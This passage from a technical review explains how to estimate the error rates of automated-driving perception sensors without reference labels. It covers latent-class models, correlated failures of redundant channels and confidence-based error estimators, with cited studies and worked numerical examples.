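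The conversion also has to turn probabilities into hourly rates. Perception software typically accepts an object only after several consecutive measurements, so Berk and colleagues suggest using that waiting time as one time step. The hourly rate of false detections is then

false detections per hour = P(false alarm) × P(area is empty) × time steps per hour.

If each step lasts half a second, the area is empty 90% of the time and the false-alarm probability is 0.001 per step, the sensor produces about 6.5 false detections an hour. Limiting false pedestrian detections to one per hundred hours would require a false-alarm probability of about 1.5 in a million. The cattle trial's 50,000 samples are far too few to confirm a probability that low.

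Recording only whether an area is occupied or empty discards information about position. If the camera misses a pedestrian on the left of the area and reports a non-existent one on the right, the area is still correctly marked as occupied. Dividing the road into smaller cells makes this less likely, but a radar that misplaces a pedestrian by 30 centimetres may then put her in the neighbouring cell if she is near an edge. This is the same box-matching problem that occurs between a detector and its labels, but between sensors.

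Berk and colleagues estimate the error rates with Bayesian inference, starting from a range of plausible values and narrowing it using the observed pattern counts. Their model can include extra parameters for errors that several sensors make together. On synthetic data, where the true state is known, they recovered the correct error rates as long as the model described the dependence between sensors adequately. They say the main remaining difficulty is checking whether the model does so when there is no reference truth.

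### Tests on recorded driving data

Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021) tried the method on real recordings in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*. They selected an area where five sensors' views overlapped and used a basic association method to compare the objects each sensor reported. Their reference combined high-resolution lidar with human labelling. The label-free estimates did not match the reference exactly but were of the same order of magnitude.

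This is encouraging for a method that used none of the labels. An estimate this accurate could identify a sensor that is ten or a hundred times worse than its specification, but it is too coarse to certify one that is close to its limit. If the limit is 1 miss in 10,000 and the estimate is 0.8 per 10,000, the true rate could easily be 2 or 3 per 10,000.

*Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents a fuller pipeline and applies it to object data derived from a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. The pipeline converts each sensor's object list into a map of where objects are present or absent, then estimates the error rates from the maps. Some estimates were close to the true reliabilities, but they were not robust to changes in the pipeline's parameters.

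That weakness matters more here than in an ordinary accuracy test, where a team can use the labels to pick the settings that give the best estimates. The pipeline is meant for use without labels, so a team cannot tell from its output which settings are good. It could calibrate the settings on a labelled sample, but it would have to assume that they also suit the unlabelled roads.

### A dashboard symbol with no true value to check

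In October 2026, Yang and colleagues applied a latent-class model to the lane symbol on the dashboard, for which no correct labels exist. Their method, CANDID-LKA, treats the visibility of the lane markings as the hidden state and uses three signals for each second of driving:

- whether the dashboard shows the lane as not detected
- whether a separate camera system has a confidence below 0.5 in the lane line
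- whether the driver steers hard within the next three seconds, meaning with a torque above the 95th percentile for that vehicle

The separate system is openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that runs on a device behind the windscreen. The 39,800 seconds of recordings cover 13 vehicle models and 89 routes, and come from a collection of deliberately selected difficult driving. Yang and colleagues dropped the last three seconds of each clip for this analysis because the steering signal covers the next three seconds, which left 37,353 seconds.

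The model estimated that visibility was degraded in 13% of seconds. The dashboard symbol had a sensitivity of 0.47, so it showed "not detected" in fewer than half of those seconds. Its specificity was 0.84. Yang and colleagues' results show that the makes differed widely (95% confidence intervals in brackets).

| Make | Vehicle models | Seconds recorded | Sensitivity of the symbol | Specificity of the symbol | Low-confidence episodes without any warning |
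|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 39,800 | 0.47 (0.34–0.62) | 0.84 (0.74–0.92) | about 50% |
| Toyota and Lexus | 8 | 16,605 | 0.46 (0.20–0.67) | 0.75 (0.56–0.92) | 50% |
| Hyundai | 4 | 18,744 | 0.44 (0.33–0.63) | 0.89 (0.83–0.94) | 54% |
| Honda | 1 | 4,451 | 0.79 (0.75–0.89) | 0.98 (0.94–0.99) | 10% |

The last column does not depend on the latent-class model. It covers periods in which openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds, and gives the share in which the symbol never changed to "not detected". When the symbol did change, it usually did so in the first second. A late change would be easier to excuse than no change.

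A "not detected" warning from the symbol is also weak evidence that the markings are hard to see. Of every 1,000 seconds, about 130 are degraded. The symbol shows the warning in 61 of these and in about 139 of the other 870, so only 30% of its warnings fall in degraded seconds. The share would be lower in ordinary driving, where degraded seconds are rarer.

Honda's figures rest on a single vehicle model and 80 clips. When Yang and colleagues kept only every fifth second, to reduce the similarity between neighbouring data points, Honda's estimated sensitivity rose from 0.79 to 0.95, while the overall estimate moved only from 0.47 to 0.49. The makes also record status in different forms. Toyota records a display state, Hyundai a confidence level from 0 to 3, and Honda a continuous probability, which Yang and colleagues split at a threshold of 0.5, as they did with openpilot's confidence. That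 similarity may explain some of Honda's closer agreement with openpilot. Yang and colleagues caution that routes, regions and sample sizes differ too much for a fair comparison of brands.

Yang and colleagues also examined what happened when the symbol showed "detected" while openpilot's confidence was low. This happened for 216 seconds in every hour of driving. In 78% of these seconds the driver was already steering, mostly through a sharp turn. In the rest, the driver was leaving the steering to the car, and the car's position in the lane varied more over the next three seconds, with a median standard deviation of 12.2 centimetres, compared with 4.2 when both systems detected the lane. After adjustment for speed, the planned path and the vehicle model, the difference was 5.4 centimetres, which they describe as about 60% more variation.

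Part of that extra movement may be measurement noise, because the lane position also comes from openpilot, whose readings are noisier when its confidence is low. Yang and colleagues reply that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight. But those comparisons were also between seconds with low and high confidence, so the noise could still differ. An independent record of the car's path, such as precise satellite positioning on a lane-level map, would show whether the car actually moved more.

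### What did the hidden state turn out to be?

A latent-class model finds the two-way split that best explains the agreement between its signals, and the researchers decide what that split represents. Yang and colleagues interpret it as whether visibility of the markings was degraded, citing its close match with openpilot's confidence. They estimate that confidence was low in 80% of degraded seconds and 1% of the others.

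Of the 4,054 seconds in which openpilot had low confidence, the symbol showed "not detected" in 1,818, or 45%. The full model, with its three signals and hidden state, gives a similar figure, 47%. Yang and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that the result does not depend on the driver signal. But it also means that the model did little more than treat openpilot as an almost perfect reference. Openpilot has its own camera, mounting position and software, so a factory camera may detect a line when openpilot does not, in which case the "detected" symbol is correct.

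Openpilot's confidence does not seem to depend mainly on the markings either. It was low in 13% of seconds on faded markings and 8% on clear ones. After adjustment for other conditions, the estimated odds of low confidence were 31% higher on faded or low-contrast markings, but the data were also consistent with no effect. Driving about 30 km/h faster cut the odds by 85%, and sharper curves raised them significantly.

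Curves are a particular problem because they also affect the steering signal. On a sharp bend, openpilot tends to lose confidence and the driver turns the wheel hard, even if the paint is fresh. Drivers made a hard steering input after 27% of silent seconds but after only 6% of seconds in which both systems detected the lane. Once Yang and colleagues adjusted for the sideways acceleration that the planned path required, the difference disappeared (ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.62 to 1.27). Hard steering was therefore a sign of a bend and gave little or no information about lost markings.

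The model assumes that openpilot and the driver err independently, so it must attribute their agreement on bends to the hidden state. It may therefore classify some seconds on bends as degraded even when the markings are visible. The dashboard symbol did not respond to curvature in any make, so it would appear to have missed these seconds, and its estimated sensitivity would be too low.

Alternatively, bends may make lane lines harder to detect, for example because the lines leave the camera's view sooner. The 47% would then be a fair estimate of what the symbol indicates. The three signals are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but people could tell by looking at a sample of the video, a check that Yang and colleagues propose as future work. The reviewers would have to judge what a camera could detect, not just whether the paint looks worn.

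### Why a good fit is weak evidence

The model can usually reproduce the observed frequencies of three yes-or-no signals exactly, even when the signals do not err independently, because it has seven adjustable numbers and the data contain only seven free frequencies. A false independence assumption therefore may not show up as a poor fit, as false assumptions do in many statistical models.

Yang and colleagues could therefore only test different amounts of dependence. They refitted the model with the error correlation between the symbol and openpilot fixed at 25%, 50% and 100% of its largest possible value. The symbol's estimated sensitivity was 0.42, 0.39 and 0.45, all below the original 0.47. These estimates still support their conclusion that the symbol misses about half of the degraded seconds. But the test covers only errors shared by the two cameras. Curves also link openpilot to the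 driver's steering, which would tend to bias the estimate in the opposite direction.

Adding sources or populations can provide more free frequencies than unknowns. Four sources supply 15 free frequencies for nine unknowns. Two sources in three populations supply nine for seven, as *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* notes for two coronavirus tests. The spare frequencies can be used to estimate dependence, with each added term using up one.

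More populations help only if the error rates stay the same across them, and the lane data suggest they may not. Suppose a team used clear and faded markings as its two populations. Openpilot's low-confidence seconds were more common on faded markings, so a symbol with constant error rates should also have shown "not detected" more often there. Hyundai's and Honda's symbols did, but Toyota's showed it in 21% of seconds on faded markings, compared with 31% on clear ones, apparently because it switched back to "detected" sooner on faded markings.

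With four sources, a team can at least look for signs that the model fits poorly. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) measured how well the usual checks work. The study simulated four tests in which only tests 1 and 2 made shared errors, then fitted a model that assumed independence. It covered 504 combinations of settings, with 1,000 data sets for each.

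The most sensitive check detected a problem in 74% of the data sets but was much worse at locating it. It flagged tests 1 and 2 in only 12% of the data sets and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in 65%.

For example, in one of their settings each of the four tests is right 90% of the time, so every pair would agree in 82% of cases if no errors were shared. Shared errors raise the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The model fits this higher agreement by overestimating the accuracy of tests 1 and 2 and adjusting its other estimates to match. It then predicts 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, which actually agree in 82% of cases. The mismatch therefore appears between the two tests that fit the model's assumption of no shared errors.

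In a car, an engineer could see a warning about the lidar and radar when two cameras are in fact sharing errors. Adding a dependence term for the lidar and radar would then adjust for the wrong pair. The checks identified the right pair in some settings, mainly when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2. But a team without labels does not know in advance which of its sensors are accurate.

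The model's 95% intervals did not reveal the problem either. Across the simulations, the intervals for the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 cases per data set, this fell to about 5%, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

Even so, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence gave much better estimates than the usual alternative of treating one imperfect test as the truth. A team that would otherwise use its lidar as the reference for its camera therefore has good reason to prefer a latent-class model, even a flawed one. To judge the model's estimates against a strict performance target, the team also needs evidence about shared errors from a source other than the agreement pattern, such as a labelled sample or knowledge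 of how each sensor fails.

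## Whether perception errors are independent

Conditional independence matters for sensor redundancy as well as for label-free estimates. Manufacturers fit a camera, a lidar and a radar partly so that one sensor can detect what another misses, but the extra sensors add little safety if they usually miss the same things.

### From correlation to joint failures

Take two channels, each a sensor with its own detection software, and let each miss a pedestrian with probability p. The correlation ρ between their errors is the covariance of the two errors divided by p(1 − p), the variance of each:

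ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Rearranging gives the joint failure rate:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Suppose each of two channels misses a pedestrian with probability p = 0.001. If their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), both channels miss one pedestrian in a million. If ρ = 0.6, both miss about six in ten thousand, which is 600 times as many and only 40% fewer than a single channel would miss. Even ρ = 0.01 makes joint misses 11 times as frequent as they would be under independence. When p is small, the probability that the second channel misses a pedestrian the first has missed is roughly p + ρ, so the channels are close to independent only if ρ is far smaller than p.

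Two channels can have correlated errors even if they share no components. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain this by differences in difficulty. Some situations are hard for any design, so when one channel fails, the situation is more likely to be a hard one, and the other channel is more likely to fail too. For example, suppose one pedestrian in a hundred wears dark clothes at dusk, and each channel independently misses a random tenth of these people but no one else. Each channel's overall miss rate is 0.001, but both miss one pedestrian in 10,000, a hundred times the rate under independence. The correlation is about 0.1. A team could remove it by analysing dark-clothed pedestrians separately, but only if it knew every condition that makes a pedestrian hard to detect.

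### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as software engineers once hoped. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

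The programs were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of the same tests. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3.

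In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other applications, and their programs had at most about a thousand lines. Diversity still helps. According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), experiments with diverse software show an average improvement of one or two orders of magnitude in the probability of failure. That is a large benefit, but much smaller than multiplying two small failure rates would suggest.

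### How much testing redundancy could save

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, asked the same question about neural networks. They first estimated how much data a direct proof of safety would need. In their best case, they start from one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres, the rate in German traffic in 2019, and count one camera frame for every ten metres driven. They require the car to be ten times safer than human drivers and allow perception to cause half of the remaining fatal accidents. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output at the time.

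Two independent channels would reduce the required test data to about 52 million frames, if the system fails only when both channels fail. Each channel's failure rate could then be as high as the square root of the system's tolerable rate, which takes far less data to show. But if the channels' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the requirement rises to about 37 billion frames.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured far higher correlations. They trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters or small photographs, and the correlation between the two networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Using different architectures and starting weights barely changed the correlation. Training the two networks on separate data lowered it more, from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs.

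They also tried to make the networks' errors independent by penalising each network during training for repeating the other's mistakes. A strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy on letters fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation at around 0.5 but raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

A third experiment simulated different sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from five angles. The average correlation was about 0.25, and training for independence gave no further benefit. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that even their lowest correlations would reduce the data requirement by at most a factor of ten. These are early results on simple images, and viewing a digit from different angles is a poor substitute for using sensors as different as a camera and a radar.

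Proving that the correlation is low, in order to reduce later testing, takes about as much labelled data as proving safety directly. To get most of the reduction, a team must show that ρ is no larger than about p, which means that joint failures are no more frequent than about 2p². But p² is the tolerable failure rate of the whole system. Showing that joint failures stay below twice that rate takes at least 1.5/p² trials without a joint failure, half the 3/p² needed to prove safety directly. Gottschalk and colleagues use the sampling error of the correlation coefficient instead and arrive at about 2.7/p².

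Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at very high levels of reliability, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. They also argue that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

### Camera and lidar on the same streets

Sensors that work on different physical principles should have less correlated errors. For example, direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar continues to measure distances. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that some pairs of sensors have completely uncorrelated errors, and that camera and lidar err in different ways even in bad weather, which affects both.

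Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide data for checking part of this in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the nuScenes validation set and recorded which detectors found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns below are calculated from their percentages.

| Objects | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Correlation |
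|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Cars | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% | 0.49 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

Using sensors that rely on different physics does seem to make errors less correlated. All these correlations are below those that Gottschalk and colleagues found between networks looking at the same image, and the lowest is at close range, where a miss is most urgent. But even within 10 metres, both detectors miss the same object almost twice as often as they would if their errors were independent. If a correlation of 0.16 also held for two channels that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, both would miss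 about 1.6 in 10,000, which is about a sixth of the rate for one channel alone but 160 times the rate for independent errors.

The correlation may not be the same for such rare misses. The miss rates in the table are high because they include many distant and partly hidden objects, and because a detected box counts only if it overlaps the labelled one enough. The rare misses that matter most, those of a visible pedestrian nearby, could have quite different causes. Cao and colleagues also did not study radar, false detections or weather, so their data cannot settle the argument about bad weather.

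The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the sensor, because the camera and lidar detectors are different networks. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared seven detectors on images from a driving simulator, mostly with the same camera view. Two versions of the YOLO detector were both wrong on 14.5% of objects, while FCOS and SSD, whose architectures differ, were both wrong on only 7.1%. If the errors were independent, either figure would have been less than 4%. Changing the architecture can therefore remove many shared errors without changing the sensor, although it barely helped in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments. Nagao and Machida count false detections as well as misses, so their figures are not directly comparable with those for camera and lidar.

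Some causes of error affect several sensors, even when the sensors work on different physical principles. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) describes earlier work that identified reflective and transparent objects as hazards for both camera and lidar. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes software faults that freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it, and outside disturbances combined with wear or a shift in a sensor's position.

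*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) recommends separate channels, such as one using cameras and another using radar and lidar, instead of merging all sensors into one. Each channel should be able to drive the car safely if the other is unavailable. This protects against mud on a camera lens and against a fault in shared fusion software, but a half-hidden pedestrian 50 metres away is still just as hard for either channel to detect.

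### The effect on label-free estimates

Shared errors can leave a label-free estimate almost unchanged while the true error rate nearly doubles. In the earlier latent-class example, the three detectors have accuracies of 0.974, 0.922 and 0.879, and their errors are independent.

Now let all three also fail together in a further 2% of frames, perhaps those with people in dark coats, and behave as before in the other 98%. The agreement rates rise only slightly, from 90%, 86% and 82% to 90.2%, 86.3% and 82.4%. After rescaling, the formula gives

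c₁ = √(0.804 × 0.7256 / 0.6472) = 0.949,

so the first detector's estimated accuracy is still about 0.975 and its estimated error about 2.5%. Its true error is 0.98 × 2.6% + 2%, or 4.5%. The estimates for the other two detectors are also about 2 percentage points too low, because the formula treats the shared mistakes as correct answers.

The discrepancy can be much larger for better detectors. If each detector makes one independent error in 100,000 frames and all three fail together in one frame in 1,000, the estimated error rate stays near one in 100,000, about a hundred times too low.

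Adding dependence terms to the latent-class model can account for errors that some of the sources share. But if a pedestrian is imperceptible to every source, however many there are, their outputs are the same as they would be for an empty road, so the model counts the frame as empty.

Labelling can reveal these cases if the labeller can see what the sensors missed. In the example with 2% shared failures, the three detectors are wrong in about one in forty of the frames on which they all agree, so checking 300 of those frames would expose seven or eight errors. If shared failures occurred in one frame in 1,000, it would take about 3,000 labelled frames to have a 95% chance of finding one.

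### Planning tests for weakly dependent sensors

Another approach is to account for the dependence in the test plan. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, model three identical sensors that vote, so the system errs when at least two of them do. They calculate how long an individual sensor must be tested without error to give 95% confidence that the system makes at most one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours.

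The test takes 40 hours if the sensors err independently. If their errors have a correlation of 0.0001, it takes 5,900 hours, which a fleet of test cars could manage. If the sensors always err together, it takes 19.2 million hours, the same as for a single sensor.

The method is useful if the correlation is that small. With a correlation of 0.16, the close-range figure for camera and lidar, the same model gives about 7.5 million hours of testing, so the redundancy would save only around 60%. Persistent safety-relevant errors may well be less correlated than the ordinary misses in nuScenes, but Berk and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to demonstrate this, and they expect that to require still more testing.

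### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently. Their system has a complex channel A, which will sometimes fail, and a channel B so simple that it may have no faults at all. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, meaning an occasion when the system must act, and let pB be the probability that B is imperfect. Since B can fail only if it is imperfect,

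P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

The multiplication is valid because B's design determines whether it contains a fault, so a difficult demand that makes A more likely to fail cannot make B more likely to be imperfect. The bound is also conservative, since it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail at most once per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does not depend on software. If assessors put the chance of a design fault in the secondary system at 1%, a figure invented here for illustration, the bound is one failure per 100,000 demands. Assessors do not know pA and pB exactly, and their doubts about the two may be related. Littlewood and Rushby show how to obtain a conservative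 bound even then, under assumptions they consider plausible.

For a car, the simple channel might be a program that brakes whenever at least five lidar points lie above the road surface in the car's path. An engineer could probably prove that the program does this. But Littlewood and Rushby's "perfection" means that the whole channel never has a critical failure, however long it operates. If a pedestrian returns only four points, the car hits her even though the program follows its specification.

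In Cao and colleagues' data, 13.7% of pedestrians were visible to the camera detector but not to the lidar detector, so such cases are unlikely to be negligible. The rules they extracted associate these cases with fewer than five lidar points. An assessor would therefore have to set pB close to 1, which would bring the bound close to pA, the failure rate of the complex channel alone. Braking for a single lidar point would catch more pedestrians, but it would also make the vehicle brake for spray or stray reflections.

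Simple safety monitors face the same difficulty. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) considers a monitor that switches to a conventional backup when a machine-learning function is about to go wrong. If the monitor checks only the inputs, its design requires enough knowledge of how the function responds to them, unless the function can report its own errors. If it checks the outputs, it needs criteria for a valid output. When a detector reports an empty road, the obvious criterion is whether the road is empty, and determining that is the original perception problem.

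*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs a machine-learning layer with a verifiable safety layer and proves that the safety layer protects against certain failures of the machine-learning layer. The proof explicitly assumes that the safety layer is reliable.

Littlewood and Rushby's argument can still support part of a perception claim. A proof could show that the braking program always responds to five points in the car's path, which would rule out faults in that program. The team would still have to measure how often a real pedestrian returns fewer than five points, for different distances, clothes and degrees of concealment. This is an ordinary failure rate, and the failures are probably correlated with the camera's misses, because distance and concealment make a pedestrian harder for both sensors to detect.

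## A model's own confidence as a measure of its accuracy

A detector also attaches a *confidence* to each output, a number between 0 and 1 meant to indicate how likely the output is to be right. A box around the woman in the dark coat might have a confidence of 0.62, and a box around a man under a street lamp 0.97. Every car in a fleet can easily record these numbers without a second sensor.

### Confidence, calibration and ensemble disagreement

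In formal terms, confidence values are *calibrated* if, for every confidence c,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c.

Calibration describes how well the confidence a model gives each output matches its accuracy over many outputs. Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence may not help distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. For example, a detector that is right 90% of the time and assigns 0.9 to every output is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 10% are wrong.

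*Ensemble disagreement* is how often separately trained copies of a network, like the two in Jiang and Baek's experiment, give different answers to the same input. The copies can each be highly confident even when they contradict each other.

The disagreement rate between models in a large ensemble equals their average error rate if the share of models that predict a pedestrian matches how often one is present. Suppose a share q of the models predicts a pedestrian in each of a set of images, and a share q of those images contains one. A randomly chosen model gives a false positive with probability q(1 − q) and a false negative with probability (1 − q)q, so it errs with probability 2q(1 − q). Two randomly chosen models disagree with the same probability. At q = 0.7, both probabilities are 42%.

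This would explain Jiang and Baek's result. But the condition is a form of calibration, and it can fail when all the models make the same mistake.

### From confidence values to an error rate

The simplest estimator, average confidence, puts the error rate at one minus the mean confidence.

Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, uses confidence only to sort the outputs:

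1. Measure the error rate on labelled data.
2. Find a threshold such that the share of labelled outputs with a confidence below it equals that error rate.
3. On the new, unlabelled data, take the share of outputs below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

For example, a detector classifies ten labelled daytime image crops as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The answers with confidences of 0.86 and 0.60 are wrong, so the error rate is 20%. With a threshold of 0.75, two of the ten outputs fall below it, which is also 20%. One of those two is right, and one of the errors lies above the threshold, but the method requires only that the share of outputs below the threshold equal the error rate.

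At dusk, the same detector classifies ten unlabelled crops with confidences of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78, 0.73, 0.69, 0.62 and 0.55. Four are below 0.75, so the estimated error rate is 40%.

Zang and colleagues describe two further estimators that use the same confidence values. Difference of confidences starts from the measured daytime error rate and adds the drop in average confidence. Reweighting sorts the labelled outputs into confidence bands, measures the error rate in each band and adjusts for how common each band is in the new data. With two bands divided at 0.75, the four methods give these results for the dusk crops:

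| Estimator | Calculation | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 1 − 0.791 | 20.9% |
| Difference of confidences | 20% + (20.9% − 13.2%) | 27.7% |
| Reweighting by confidence band | 60% × 1/8 + 40% × 1/2 | 27.5% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The estimates range from 21% to 40% because each method assumes that a different daytime relationship still holds at dusk. On the daytime crops, average confidence would have given 13.2% instead of the true 20%, so the detector was already overconfident there. The other three methods correct for this overconfidence, but only by the amount measured with the daytime labels. Garg and colleagues note that some threshold would also give the right answer for the new data. That threshold may differ from the old one, and finding it would require labels.

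### What a calibration check can establish

Inferring a low error rate from high average confidence assumes that confidence is calibrated on the labelled data, that it remains calibrated in the new condition, and that every error occurs in an output that has a confidence value. The thresholded method replaces calibration with the weaker assumption that the share of outputs below the threshold still matches the error rate in the new condition.

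Checking calibration takes more labels at high confidence values than at moderate ones. To show that outputs with a confidence of 0.9999 are wrong at most once in 10,000 cases, a team needs about 30,000 independent labelled outputs without an error. The same zero-failure bound applies to counting errors directly, so confidence values save labels only if the team can reuse the calibration in conditions other than the one it checked.

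A detector can also be calibrated on average but badly overconfident about a small group. Suppose 1,000 outputs have a confidence of 0.9, and 20 of them concern wheelchair users. If 5 of those 20 and 895 of the other 980 are right, 90% of the outputs are right overall. The detector would pass a calibration check on all 1,000 outputs, even though 15 of the 20 outputs about wheelchair users are wrong.

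### A missed pedestrian has no confidence value

Many camera detectors score candidate boxes and discard those below a cut-off. If the woman's box scores 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.3, the detector does not report her, and the average includes no confidence value for her.

Suppose a detector reports six of the ten pedestrians on a street at dusk, each with a confidence of 0.95, and misses the other four. The average confidence implies an error rate of 5%, which could be a fair estimate of the share of reported boxes that are wrong, but it doesn't account for the four missed pedestrians.

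The estimated error rate can even fall when the detector misses difficult pedestrians. If it had reported the other four with a confidence of 0.5 each, the average confidence would have been 0.77 and the estimated error rate 23%. When their scores fall below the cut-off, the estimate drops to 5%, although the detector has got worse. An alarm triggered by a drop in average confidence would not go off.

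A team could keep the scores that the detector normally discards, or have the detector give an answer for every small patch of the scene. When the detector misses a pedestrian, it would then still output "no pedestrian" with a confidence that the team can check. But nearly all patches are empty, so an average over all of them would mostly measure how well the detector recognises empty road. If a scene has 10,000 patches and a pedestrian occupies one of them, missing that pedestrian adds only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. The team would need a separate estimate for occupied patches, but without labels it does not know which patches are occupied.

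Disagreement between the models in an ensemble is somewhat better than a single model's confidence at revealing missed pedestrians. If one model produces a box for a pedestrian and another does not, the difference marks a possible miss, even though the second model has no confidence value for that pedestrian. Running a single model again on a perturbed image can reveal some misses in a similar way. Both methods fail when every model or every run misses the pedestrian.

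### Why confidence understated a radar detector's errors

The coastal radar study by Zang and colleagues, released in November 2026, avoids the problem of missing outputs because its detector classifies every range cell (a narrow slice of distance) as either a target or clutter (unwanted echoes from the sea). If the detector misses a buoy, it still outputs "clutter" with a confidence score. The study therefore mainly tests whether the relation between confidence and error holds when conditions change.

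The radar recorded about a minute of data every hour, in seas that ranged from fairly calm to rough. The targets were two steel buoys, passing cargo ships and a simulated target that Zang and colleagues added to the recordings. The eight detectors, two for each of four sea states, were each tested on 70 recordings, which gave 560 estimates per method.

Average confidence can understate a model's error rate when conditions differ from those in training. In an invented example, a detector examines 100 cells, 20 of which contain a target. The sea is rougher than it was in training, and the detector classifies all 100 cells as clutter, each with a confidence of 0.95. Average confidence gives an error rate of 5%, but the true rate is 20% because the detector has missed every target.

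Zang and colleagues explain this by treating average confidence as a measure of the distance between the detector's probabilities and its own answers. No other set of labels can be closer to those probabilities, since the detector always picks the class it gives the highest probability. A detector that consistently favours "clutter" therefore gets a low estimated error rate however many targets it misses.

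The proof explains a tendency to underestimate errors, but overestimates are also possible. If a detector is always right but its confidence is only 0.8, its estimated error rate is 20% and its true error rate is zero. Zang and colleagues show that the estimate must be too low if it is smaller than the *pseudo-label shift*, the gap between the proportions of the detector's answers and the true proportions, because the true error rate cannot be smaller than this gap. In the earlier example, the detector reports targets in 0% of cells instead of 20%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. In the radar data, average confidence was fairly accurate when the gap was small and became much less accurate as the gap grew.

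### Matching the outputs to expected proportions

Zang and colleagues' alternative uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Instead of the detector's own answers, it uses labels in the same proportions as in the training data:

1. Take one label per cell, in this case 80 "clutter" labels and 20 "target" labels.
2. Calculate the cost of giving each label to each cell, which is one minus the probability that the detector assigned to that class.
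3. Distribute the labels so that the total cost is as low as possible.
4. Take the average cost as the estimated error rate.

In the example, the detector gave every cell a 95% probability of clutter and a 5% probability of a target. A "clutter" label costs 0.05 and a "target" label costs 0.95, so the estimate is

(80 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.95) / 100 = 0.23.

This estimate of 23% is much closer to the true 20% than the 5% from average confidence. A second version of the method reduces the influence of extreme costs. It chooses a cost threshold using labelled data, as average thresholded confidence does for its own threshold, and calculates the share of assigned labels with a cost at or above it. In this example, any threshold between 0.05 and 0.95 gives exactly 20%.

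Zang and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to five classes, one for clutter and the rest for different targets. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the estimated and true error rates.

| Estimator | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Reweighting by confidence band | 32.0 | 34.5 | 35.9 | 36.0 |
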